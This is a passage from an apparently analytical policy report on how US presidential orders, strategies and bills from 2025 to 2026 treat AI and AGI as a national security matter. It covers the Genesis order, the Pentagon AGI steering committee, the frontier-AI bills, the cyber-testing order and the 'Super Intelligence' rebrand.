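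Trump's six priority fields are advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. All have military uses, but none is a branch of warfare. The order lists national security as one benefit alongside cheaper energy and more productive workers. Trump compared the mission to the Manhattan Project, but only in "urgency and ambition". Genesis is supposed to improve research in general, not produce a single weapon as the Manhattan Project did. Still, the laboratories of the department in charge grew out of that project and continue to design nuclear weapons, so weapons designers will probably use the platform.

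Genesis also shows that a leader can value the capacity to innovate without valuing the most general models. A foundation model for materials can't write a speech or plan a campaign. Sullivan's favourite example of rapid progress was an even narrower system, which only predicted protein structures. By 2018, he said, scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, largely by hand. Four years later, Google DeepMind had used the system to release predictions for hundreds of millions. The agents on the Genesis platform are more general, since they have to form hypotheses and organise experiments, but Kratsios called AI "a scientific tool", and the order doesn't rely on AGI.

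The order is weaker evidence of what Trump will pay for, because it comes with no money and its most expensive steps are "subject to available appropriations". It did give officials 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, and 270 days, until August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. Such a demonstration can succeed without making American science more productive, so the better test will be whether the laboratories make discoveries they couldn't have made before.

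### Five mentions in the National Security Strategy

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), published within weeks of the Genesis order, is supposed to rank the country's interests. AI does not rank very high in it. Trump's drafters call border security "the primary element of national security", and mention AI five times in 29 pages:

- The drafters want American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", to lead the world.
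- Cheap energy will help America keep its advantage in technologies "such as AI".
- AI is one of the fields that "will decide the future of military power", along with quantum computing and autonomous systems.
- The Gulf states have backed America's "superior AI technology".
- The Middle East will attract investment in nuclear energy, AI and defence technologies.

Only the third mention of AI is about military power. It lists autonomous systems separately from AI, so the drafters apparently thought AI would give armed forces more than better drones, but they didn't explain what.

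The strategy does make a strong version of the capacity-to-innovate argument, though AI plays a small part in it. It describes the economy as "the necessary foundation of our military" and calls for industrial strength to be the highest priority of economic policy. Its section on Asia states that "maintaining American economic and technological preeminence is the surest way" to prevent a large war in the long term. It aims for a virtuous circle in which deterrence protects trade, and the resulting wealth pays for more deterrence. In August 2026, a White House science and technology document quoted the strategy's goal of keeping America the most "scientifically and technologically advanced" country (White House (2026)).

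The economic forecast suggests that the drafters didn't expect AI to transform growth. They hoped the American economy would grow from $30 trillion in 2025 to $40 trillion in the 2030s. Reaching that by 2035 would take growth of about 2.9% a year, a rate the country has often reached without AI. People who expected AGI within a few years would probably have forecast much more, unless they were being cautious in public.

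### How much of each document is about the military

The table compares how much of each document covers building up the country's technology and economy with how much covers military and intelligence use. Units differ between rows, so figures can only be compared within a row. Most rows leave out subjects such as diplomacy and protection against spies.

| Document | Chips, energy, science and industry | Military and intelligence use |
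|---|---|---|
| Commission report, 2021 | 8 of 16 chapters | 4 of 16 chapters |
| Biden's memorandum, 2024 | 1 of 6 main groups of orders | 2 of 6 main groups of orders |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | 14 of 30 sections | 2 of 30 sections |
| Genesis order, 2025 | All 6 priority fields | None of the 6 |
| National Security Strategy, 2025 | 4 of 5 mentions of AI | 1 of 5 mentions of AI |

Biden's memorandum is the exception, partly because he wrote it for security agencies and had already dealt with the rest of the economy in his earlier executive order. Genesis may likewise focus less on security because Trump assigned it to a science agency. The Action Plan is the fairest test of White House priorities because it could have covered almost anything the government does, and it is mostly about the civilian economy.

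### Would "AI dominance" read the same for any technology?

Ford (2025) wrote in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan presents AI dominance as foundational to national security. That could reflect a belief about general AI, or it could be ordinary industrial policy that favours the AI industry.

Trump's officials use the word "dominance" for so many things that it is weak evidence of how they see general AI. The National Security Strategy has sections on "energy dominance" and "financial sector dominance". In Trump's first term, the White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary Regarding the National Strategy* called "American dominance in science and technology" vital to national security, and listed AI alongside energy, quantum information science and space. Rubio's remarks at the launch of the Action Plan are generic enough to apply to semiconductors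 too. He said that America must remain "the dominant force in artificial intelligence to promote prosperity", and that its technology should set the standard for the world (White House (2025)).

Much of the Action Plan fails this substitution test, though. It says that general-purpose models "show promise in formulating hypotheses and designing experiments", which nobody would claim for ships or steel. It also calls for giving every federal employee whose work could benefit from a frontier language model access to one, and nobody has proposed the same for quantum computers. Like most industrial policy, the plan aims to make a product at home and sell it abroad, but it also aims to change how hospitals, factories and government offices work, which is consistent with seeing AI as a general-purpose technology. The National Security Strategy is much closer to ordinary industrial policy. It treats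 AI mainly as something to export, attract investment in and supply with electricity.

The Action Plan therefore reflects a belief in the strategic importance of general AI that already exists and that companies can use now. Immigration policy shows the limits of that belief. Biden's memorandum made it "a national security priority" to help highly skilled foreigners come to work on AI, on the grounds that immigrants had done much to build the American industry. Trump's strategists refuse to open the labour market "in the name of finding 'global talent'", which suggests that his government ranks the capacity to innovate below controlling who enters the country.

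## Congress and artificial general intelligence

In December 2025, Congress passed a defence law ordering the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to study AGI. Some legislators clearly take seriously the argument that AGI would be a turning point, but the order is modest compared with what a commission had urged a year earlier, which was for Congress to fund building AGI.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

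The first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor how trade with China affects national security. All 12 commissioners approved the report.

They proposed that Congress give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also proposed that the defence secretary give AI equipment a "DX Rating", the highest priority in US defence contracting. A chip maker that couldn't fill every order would then have to supply the AGI project first.

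The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains", then added that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is higher and close to what researchers call superintelligence, so a machine that only equalled people would meet just the first. This is a serious flaw in a plan for a race, because officials could not have agreed on when they had won.

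Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, explained it to Axios (2025) the following February. He made the turning-point argument that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". He also thought Washington should assume that China could surprise it at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. When asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he conceded there were risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. This didn't address the question, since an AGI that nobody controls would serve neither government.

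Congress did not create the programme. When Kuiken spoke, commissioners were still taking the report around to lawmakers, who were mostly busy with the budget.

### From a hearing to a bill

On 25 March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI was plausible and its consequences so profound that the national security community should plan for it. The Pentagon was about to write a new National Defense Strategy, and Mitre suggested judging it by how well it dealt with five problems AGI could pose, including wonder weapons and instability.

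Four months later, the subcommittee's chairman, Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" of senior Pentagon officials in *S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025). The testimony may have prompted the bill, or Rounds may have invited the testimony because the subject already interested him.

Rounds treated AGI as something the Pentagon should prepare to acquire. He wanted the committee to write a strategy for adopting it, and to consider paying through "purchase commitments, financing arrangements, or loans or loan guarantees". A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that may not exist yet, which a company can show to lenders to borrow the money to build it. The bill was loosely similar to the commission's proposal but much cheaper, because it left open the possibility that the Pentagon would help finance AGI but committed no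 money.

### How the text changed

Few bills about AI become law on their own, but the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) nearly always passes, so legislators attach other proposals to it. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that an earlier version of the fiscal 2026 act included Rounds's definition of AGI. The compromise that House and Senate negotiators published in December 2025 dropped the definition and renamed the proposed Defense Department steering committee on AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used a definition from IBM to explain the term to readers.

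| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Systems that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Members | 13 named officials, plus others the secretary chooses | The same |
| Duties | Five, all about AGI | Six, about advanced AI, with AGI named in four |
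| Resources to study | Includes new ways to pay, such as loan guarantees | "Broad resource requirements" |
| Meetings | No rule | At least once every three months |
| Deadline to set it up | 1 April 2026 | The same |
| Report to Congress | 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part made public | The same |
| End date | 31 December 2027 | The same |

The 13 officials are very senior. Besides the two co-chairs, they include the second-ranking officer of each service and of the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries (including the one who runs the budget), and the head of the Pentagon's AI office.

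The biggest change is in what the committee must study. Rounds asked mainly how the Pentagon could adopt AGI and defend against an enemy's. The negotiators kept both subjects and added much more about human control. The committee must propose ways to keep human decision-making "appropriate" and study whether commanders could still override an AI system. The negotiators were also more cautious about whether particular models would lead to AGI. Rounds wanted an analysis of models that "would support achievement" of AGI, whereas the law asks about those that "could enable" it.

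Without a definition, the committee has a lot of freedom. Two of its duties cover "advanced or general purpose" AI, so members could spend most of their time on the chatbots their staff already use. The first duty should prevent this, because it requires a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. But the law doesn't specify whether "existing" means in December 2025, when Trump signed the act, or on the day the committee meets. The leading models of November 2026 were more advanced than anything available at the signing, so they now qualify under the first reading but not the second. The second reading is more useful, because it would require the committee to keep looking ahead.

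### No public sign of the committee

There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has formed the committee. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no sign, as of 30 June, that it had been set up by the April deadline or had met, and nothing seems to have appeared since. This doesn't mean that the Pentagon has broken the law, because Congress didn't require it to announce the committee or its meetings. The first document it has to publish is the January report.

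At least one senator wanted to know sooner. On 3 March Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days, in a letter published in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). His questions for the committee are sharper than those in the law:

- Could AI become good enough at AI research to give one side "an enduring AI lead"?
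- How large is the gap between American and Chinese frontier models, and how well can the Pentagon measure it?
- How might China sabotage or poison the training of American models?
- Could the United States detect a secret Chinese data centre from its power use, cooling or chip deliveries?

Banks is asking about the premises of the turning-point argument. His first question concerns the central step of the dominance doctrine. His third concerns the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, from the perspective of the country being sabotaged. But Banks doesn't claim to know that a turning point is coming. He wrote that "we do not know if this progress will occur rapidly or slowly" and that the Pentagon should prepare for both.

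The committee may be too weak to answer him. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress gave it no staff or budget and that it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They worry that its members will delegate the work to subordinates, who will write something that satisfies Congress and put off the difficult disagreements.

By a rough calculation, the law requires little of officials' time. If all 13 attended a two-hour meeting every quarter from April 2026 until the committee expires, they would spend a combined 182 hours in seven meetings. That is less than the 200 hours of staff work that Emil Michael said a single report to Congress used to take.

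The provision is therefore best understood as a hedge. Rounds and Banks are evidently concerned about AGI, but the rest of Congress voted on a 1,259-page act that also authorises most of what the armed forces do, so a member's vote for the act is weak evidence of their view on one section. There is also little sign that the Pentagon wanted the task, since the idea came from a senator and Hegseth's January strategy doesn't mention AGI.

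The committee can still be useful. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has used similar committees to speed up work on software and autonomous systems, and this one includes the people who write the budget. Its report, due in January, will show the members' views much better than the law does. If the report defines AGI, gives dated forecasts and includes a funding request, the members have probably taken the subject seriously, whereas a list of existing chatbot projects would suggest that they haven't.

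### Most of the act is about today's AI

Section 1535 is unusual even within its act. Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions, and most concern systems the Pentagon already has or could buy now. Some of these systems are as narrow as Project Maven's first detectors. Kraus describes pilot programmes in which the Army, Navy and Air Force will use AI to maintain ground vehicles, and another section expands the use of robots in the Army's munitions factories.

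Others deal with general-purpose models, but as tools to adopt and check. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists, among others:

- *Section 1532*, a ban on Pentagon use of models from DeepSeek and other companies in adversary countries, with some exceptions.
- *Section 1533*, a team to set common standards for testing and buying models.
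- *Section 1534*, a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can experiment with AI without endangering real operations.

The testing rules show how hard it is to write law for a fast-changing technology. The team has until June 2027 to finish its standards and until 1 January 2028, the day after the futures committee expires, to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems. The assessments are compulsory only for systems with at least 500 users a year, and they exclude systems used only for research. Basumallik and colleagues object that the most powerful systems might have very few users. For example, a model that helps 100 specialists break into enemy networks could escape assessment, even though a popular assistant for filling out travel forms would have to be assessed.

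Two provisions are more consistent with a belief that general AI is strategically important. One tells the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The other restricts American investment in Chinese AI, semiconductors and supercomputing, and authorises $150 million a year for two years for enforcement. Legislators therefore authorised money to slow China down but none for the committee on AGI. The turning-point argument supports limiting China's access to capital, but so does the simpler view that AI makes a country richer and stronger.

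### Bolder plans for the next defence act

Some members wanted the fiscal 2027 act to go further. In March 2026, With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) listed one proposal to add China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, and another to make the Pentagon's AI chief responsible for addressing threats from AGI.

The most detailed plan came from Pat Harrigan, a Republican representative from North Carolina. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" with much of what the futures committee lacks. It would have its own technical staff, at least half of them with graduate-level training or equivalent experience in AI or a related field. They would run wargames, write crisis plans, and develop ways to keep dangerous models from spreading, possibly borrowing from the rules that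 protect nuclear secrets. A separate cell would track China's progress. Every general and admiral would take a course covering the path to AGI.

One item in Harrigan's long amendment revived the idea of a Manhattan Project for AGI, which had been the advisory commission's top recommendation less than two years earlier. Harrigan proposed only a study. He wanted the Pentagon to assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI.

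He handled definitions better than the commission did. He defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts in a wide variety of domains, and named the domains that matter most to security, such as weapons of mass destruction, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. He also wanted the Pentagon to describe several tiers of AGI, which largely answers CNAS's objection that nobody has defined the term clearly.

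Valerie Foushee, a Democrat from the same state, was more worried about the Pentagon's own use of AI. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed a review of the "catastrophic and other significant risks" of buying and using advanced systems. Any House member can propose an amendment, so neither proposal shows what Congress as a whole thinks. The relevant subcommittee's text, published by the House Armed Services Committee, was closer to the previous act. Its AI sections covered matters such as reporting AI incidents and getting new models into use quickly.

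The House passed its version of the bill in July. The Senate's version had stalled by then. MeriTalk reported that a vote to begin debate had failed by 50 to 46 over military action against Iran and the size of the budget rather than AI. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December, but it is not yet law.

### The frontier AI bills

By late 2026 the more ambitious proposals were outside defence law. In July Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, it would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk partly by its scale, which must exceed 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1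 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes harm that a frontier model might cause by helping someone develop a weapon.

Stronger bills followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised version of the act with two new bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

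| Bill | Main sponsors | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before the companies use them internally |

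The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to the turning-point argument. A regulator who examines only models awaiting release could miss the moment when a company automates its own AI research. The draft would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. A related bill, announced by Representative Whitesides's office, would only have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation monitor AI systems that develop other AI systems.

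Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator is ready. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The commission set a higher bar for AGI, which had to surpass the best human minds at everything. A court could plausibly find that some models already on sale meet the bill's definition, so the ban might cover far more than its name suggests.

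These sponsors consider general AI strategically important, but mostly because they think it is dangerous. The commission wanted America to get AGI first. Schiff and Beyer want the government to be able to stop an American company from releasing a model, which could shrink the country's lead. They also give the main role to the Commerce Department rather than the Pentagon, since private companies control the technology they fear.

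None of the bills is law, and bipartisan support is still thin, with Maloy the only Republican behind any of the three in the table. Bipartisan interest in AI legislation extends beyond these bills, though. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate and House leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help the other bills, but Trump could veto them. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its rules would start only 18 months after it became law, which would be July 2028 if it were enacted in January 2027.

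## The executive orders of 2026: testing frontier models and renaming AI

While Congress argued over who should be able to stop a dangerous AI model, Donald Trump gave federal agencies instructions by executive order. On 2 June 2026, he told them to find out how well frontier models can hack, and on 29 September he told them to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The June order is much better evidence that his administration considers general-purpose models a matter of national security, though the September order sounds far more ambitious.

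### The model behind the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, which are software mistakes that let an outsider do things the owner never intended, such as reading a hospital's patient records. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it can also work out how to exploit them, so hackers would need much less time to prepare an attack.

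A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate within the administration over how much weight to give the danger of faster cyberattacks. In May several companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to give the government access to their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Politico reported that the original draft of the order asked developers for access up to 90 days before release. The version Trump signed asks for 30 days.

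### Test, preview and patch

The order's full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a process that should work roughly as follows:

1. *Test.* Officials develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, to measure how good AI models are at hacking.
2. *Designate.* The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models".
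3. *Preview.* The developer of a covered model gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. *Share.* The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might be companies that run power grids or banks, which can use the model to look for flaws in their own systems.
5. *Patch.* A clearinghouse led by the Treasury checks the vulnerabilities that people report, decides which are most urgent and coordinates the repairs.

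The purpose is to give defenders a head start. An attacker with the same model could find the same flaws, and a hospital remains exposed to them until the software company writes a fix and the hospital installs it. Trump also told officials to help state governments and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

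The order leaves the threshold for a covered model to the NSA's director. It will be hard to set, because software can easily try again. If a model breaks into a test network in only 5% of attempts and 50 copies each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that nobody notices the early failures. Even so, a benchmark that counted only single attempts would make the model look much safer than it is.

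The government presumably keeps the benchmark secret so that developers can't train their models on the questions and foreign hackers can't learn which techniques worry the NSA. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) share responsibility for the process and had until 1 August to set it up. The Treasury's role makes sense because banks are attractive targets for hackers. The Commerce Department already had agreements to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is only one of several offices the three departments have to consult.

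The tests are narrower than those in Joe Biden's memorandum, which also covered biological and chemical weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, such as making models act in line with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattacks.

### Neither a targeting tool nor a plan for AGI

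Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic would struggle to remove its skill at hacking without losing much of its skill at programming. A programmer repairing a flaw and a hacker exploiting it both have to find it first.

One ability thus made the whole model a security matter. For Project Maven, the Pentagon chose a task and then paid for software to do it. Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, was a company's general-purpose model, and the government later found that one of its many abilities was dangerous. Officials can't examine its hacking ability in isolation, so they want early access to a product that most customers will use for something else.

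The order isn't a plan for AGI either. It doesn't mention the term, and its benchmark covers only hacking. If a model were bad at hacking, the order would not cover it even if it could do every job in an accounting firm or automate AI research, which is the most important ability in the turning-point argument. A narrow model trained only to find flaws in code might qualify, despite the word "frontier".

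The Congressional Research Service compares covered models to dual-use technologies such as lasers and sensors, which have civilian and military uses and which governments already monitor through export controls. The comparison is a good one, except that a manufacturer generally knows how powerful a laser is before selling it, while an AI developer may not know what a new model can do until someone tests it. The process therefore has to start with a benchmark.

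The order's rationale is closest to the special-purpose argument, since Trump's officials are worried about one task that AI does better and faster. But they also want to keep examining the leading general-purpose models as companies develop them, which is a much broader interest than buying a hacking tool. They want to reassure the industry too. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the removal of Biden's AI policies, the AI Action Plan and other steps to help American developers as predecessors to the order.

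### Is the order too light?

The main objection to the voluntary system is that a company can ignore it. The Congressional Research Service describes three ways such a system could miss a dangerous model: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the preview might be too short to find the risks. The Service doesn't take sides, but suggests Congress might consider compulsory tests. Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and make approval compulsory.

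Trump ruled out that approach in the order, which bars officials from reading its section on frontier models as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies also have to pay for the work from existing budgets, and the Treasury's request for fiscal 2027 did not specifically include the clearinghouse.

The objection is largely right. Careless developers most need their models checked and are probably the least likely to volunteer them. Even a cooperative developer might hesitate, because officials may ask probing questions about how it designed and trained the model, and the government's records of those details would be an obvious target for spies.

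However, the government has more influence over developers than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Congressional Research Service reports that by early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This gives companies a good reason to show officials their next models early. An administration interested only in military targeting software would have had no reason to restrict a commercial model.

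Three days after the order, Trump signed the memorandum that told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models without delay. He wanted the most advanced models to be "broadly available to national security professionals", and he wanted people to be able to steer and control the systems. In the same week, he treated frontier models as both a danger to examine and a tool for his own staff. The two positions are consistent, because a model that can find flaws in American hospitals' software can also find them in an enemy's software.

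### From "artificial" to "Super"

Trump promoted the new name at the UN General Assembly about a week before he signed the September order. He argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Stanciuc points out that the order cites no other consultation.

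The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They don't have to rewrite old regulations, contracts or grants, as the law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, explains. The immediate change is to language and not to law, according to the lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

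The legal definition of AI also stays the same. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. This is broad enough to include a spam filter, which predicts which messages are junk, and a detector that predicts which part of an image shows a truck. A new Pentagon report describing Maven's 2017 software would therefore have to call it Super Intelligence.

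Sanders and Casar want to ban what they call by almost the same name, "artificial superintelligence". Their bill would punish developing or deploying it with up to 20 years in prison, and its broad definition also includes any AI able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The table below applies the four terms now in use to two kinds of system.

| Term | What it covers | A truck detector? | Today's frontier models? |
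|---|---|---|---|
| Covered frontier model (June order) | Models whose hacking ability passes a secret threshold | No | Those that pass |
| Super Intelligence (September order) | Everything US law defines as AI | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial superintelligence (proposed ban) | Systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | No | Plausibly some |
| Superintelligence (research usage) | Systems far beyond people in nearly all domains | No | No |

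Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to existing laws that refer to AI. The deadline was 28 November, and no proposal has become public. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the old definition. The order doesn't seem to require Kratsios to publish his draft, so he may have sent it to the president privately.

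In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, Kratsios stressed what Super Intelligence could do for economic growth, science and national competitiveness. He also described American work on testing models and argued against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. Wiley expects these points to shape the definition. They mostly amount to the capacity-to-innovate argument, and they don't settle whether the definition should cover a spam filter.

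### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the September order, the White House announced the Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with AI companies. The accord followed a White House summit with technology executives and is separate from the order, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump posted a page with his signature and those of six industry leaders: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia.

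Amodei signed four days after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The White House apparently wanted the company's cooperation on frontier AI even though the Pentagon refused to buy its models.

Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to defend working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The accord may still lead to some rules. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards.

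Clayton knows this model well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers police one another. But FINRA has power because the law requires most brokers to join it and lets the commission overrule it. An AI company could presumably leave a voluntary body whenever the body's standards became inconvenient.

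On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to carry out the accord. Its job is to coordinate the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is one of three officials helping Clayton lead it.

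Trump chose an intelligence chief when he could have chosen Kratsios or the commerce secretary, which suggests that he sees AI partly as a security matter. But his announcement compared Super Intelligence to general-purpose technologies, citing the Industrial Revolution and the internet, rather than to a weapon, and promised that it would improve Americans' lives. He attributed these comparisons to what "many say", so they are weak evidence of what he believes.

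The Force is also weaker than its name suggests. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. Its members can therefore use only the powers they already have in their own jobs. Those powers are considerable. Bessent's department, for instance, leads the clearinghouse that the June order created. If Clayton gets the companies to agree on common tests, or gets the departments to act together on the results, the Force will have a substantial effect.

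### A new sign at the Pentagon

On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. The office got a new logo and moved its website from AI.mil to SI.mil. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, calling the change "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going". He said the office's mission is to use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to achieve "decisive military superiority across every domain".

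The Pentagon also announced that existing programmes, requests for bids and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". The office still supports Maven and the War Data Platform, and still has the mission that Pete Hegseth set in January, except that the armed forces are now to become "SI-first" instead of "AI-first". Without the September order, the change would sound like the turning-point argument, with a military office created to win wars with superintelligence. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the departments of Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and State have also given their chief AI officers new titles.

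The new website names only two officials, Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes, whereas earlier versions listed others. An anonymous source told Vincent that several senior positions were vacant. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that being open about leadership during a transition builds trust and that removing the information "does the opposite". A former military official warned that secrecy about who is responsible for AI could lead to its misuse.

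Neither critic objected to the new name itself, and the Pentagon could have taken down the officials' names without it. But the new name makes it harder to notice what has changed. Someone who wants to know whether the office has started work on more general systems will learn little from its mission statement and now has fewer officials to ask.

### Trump on AI risk, September to December

During the same months, Trump became more willing to admit that AI could be dangerous:

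- *14 September.* He called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).
- *4 October.* When he announced the Force, he promised that it would protect Americans' interests but named no particular danger.
- *Early November.* He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).
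- *19 November.* He told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).
- *4 December.* He praised the new name, then added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care, according to Giella.

Trump's position changed, but only somewhat. He went from ridiculing the most extreme fear, that AI will kill everyone, to accepting that AI has dangers of some kind. Someone could hold both views, dismissing that fear while still worrying about hackers. He remained as opposed to strict regulation as before.

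He also did not make clear in these remarks which kind of AI he meant. "Too super" could refer to a system that escapes human control, but it could just as easily be a joke about the name. The June order, which he signed more than three months before he used the word "hoax", is better evidence of what worries his administration, because it names a specific danger and directs the NSA to measure it.

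### What the new name shows

The September order justifies the name change on the grounds that frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". It claims that they help Americans do what was previously impossible in science, medicine and "nearly every other domain". This describes general-purpose models, and the benefits are those of the capacity-to-innovate argument. According to Vincent, Trump and his staff also suggested that the name would commit the government to developing the technology faster, to counter America's adversaries.

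Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, defended the new term to Giella. He thinks the industry is moving from specialised algorithms towards more versatile systems, and that the name reflects this. He has a point, because the term "artificial intelligence" dates from a 1955 proposal for a research workshop and now covers both a truck detector and a model that can prove theorems. A new word for the second would be useful.

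But the order applies the new word to both. If Trump's staff wanted to mark how far frontier models have come, they should have kept "AI" for everything else. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, suggested nearly this when he rejected the order. He said that from next year Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model that is "close to" superintelligence or already there. Readers could then infer something about the system from the term, but under the order they can infer only that a federal agency wrote the document after September 2026.

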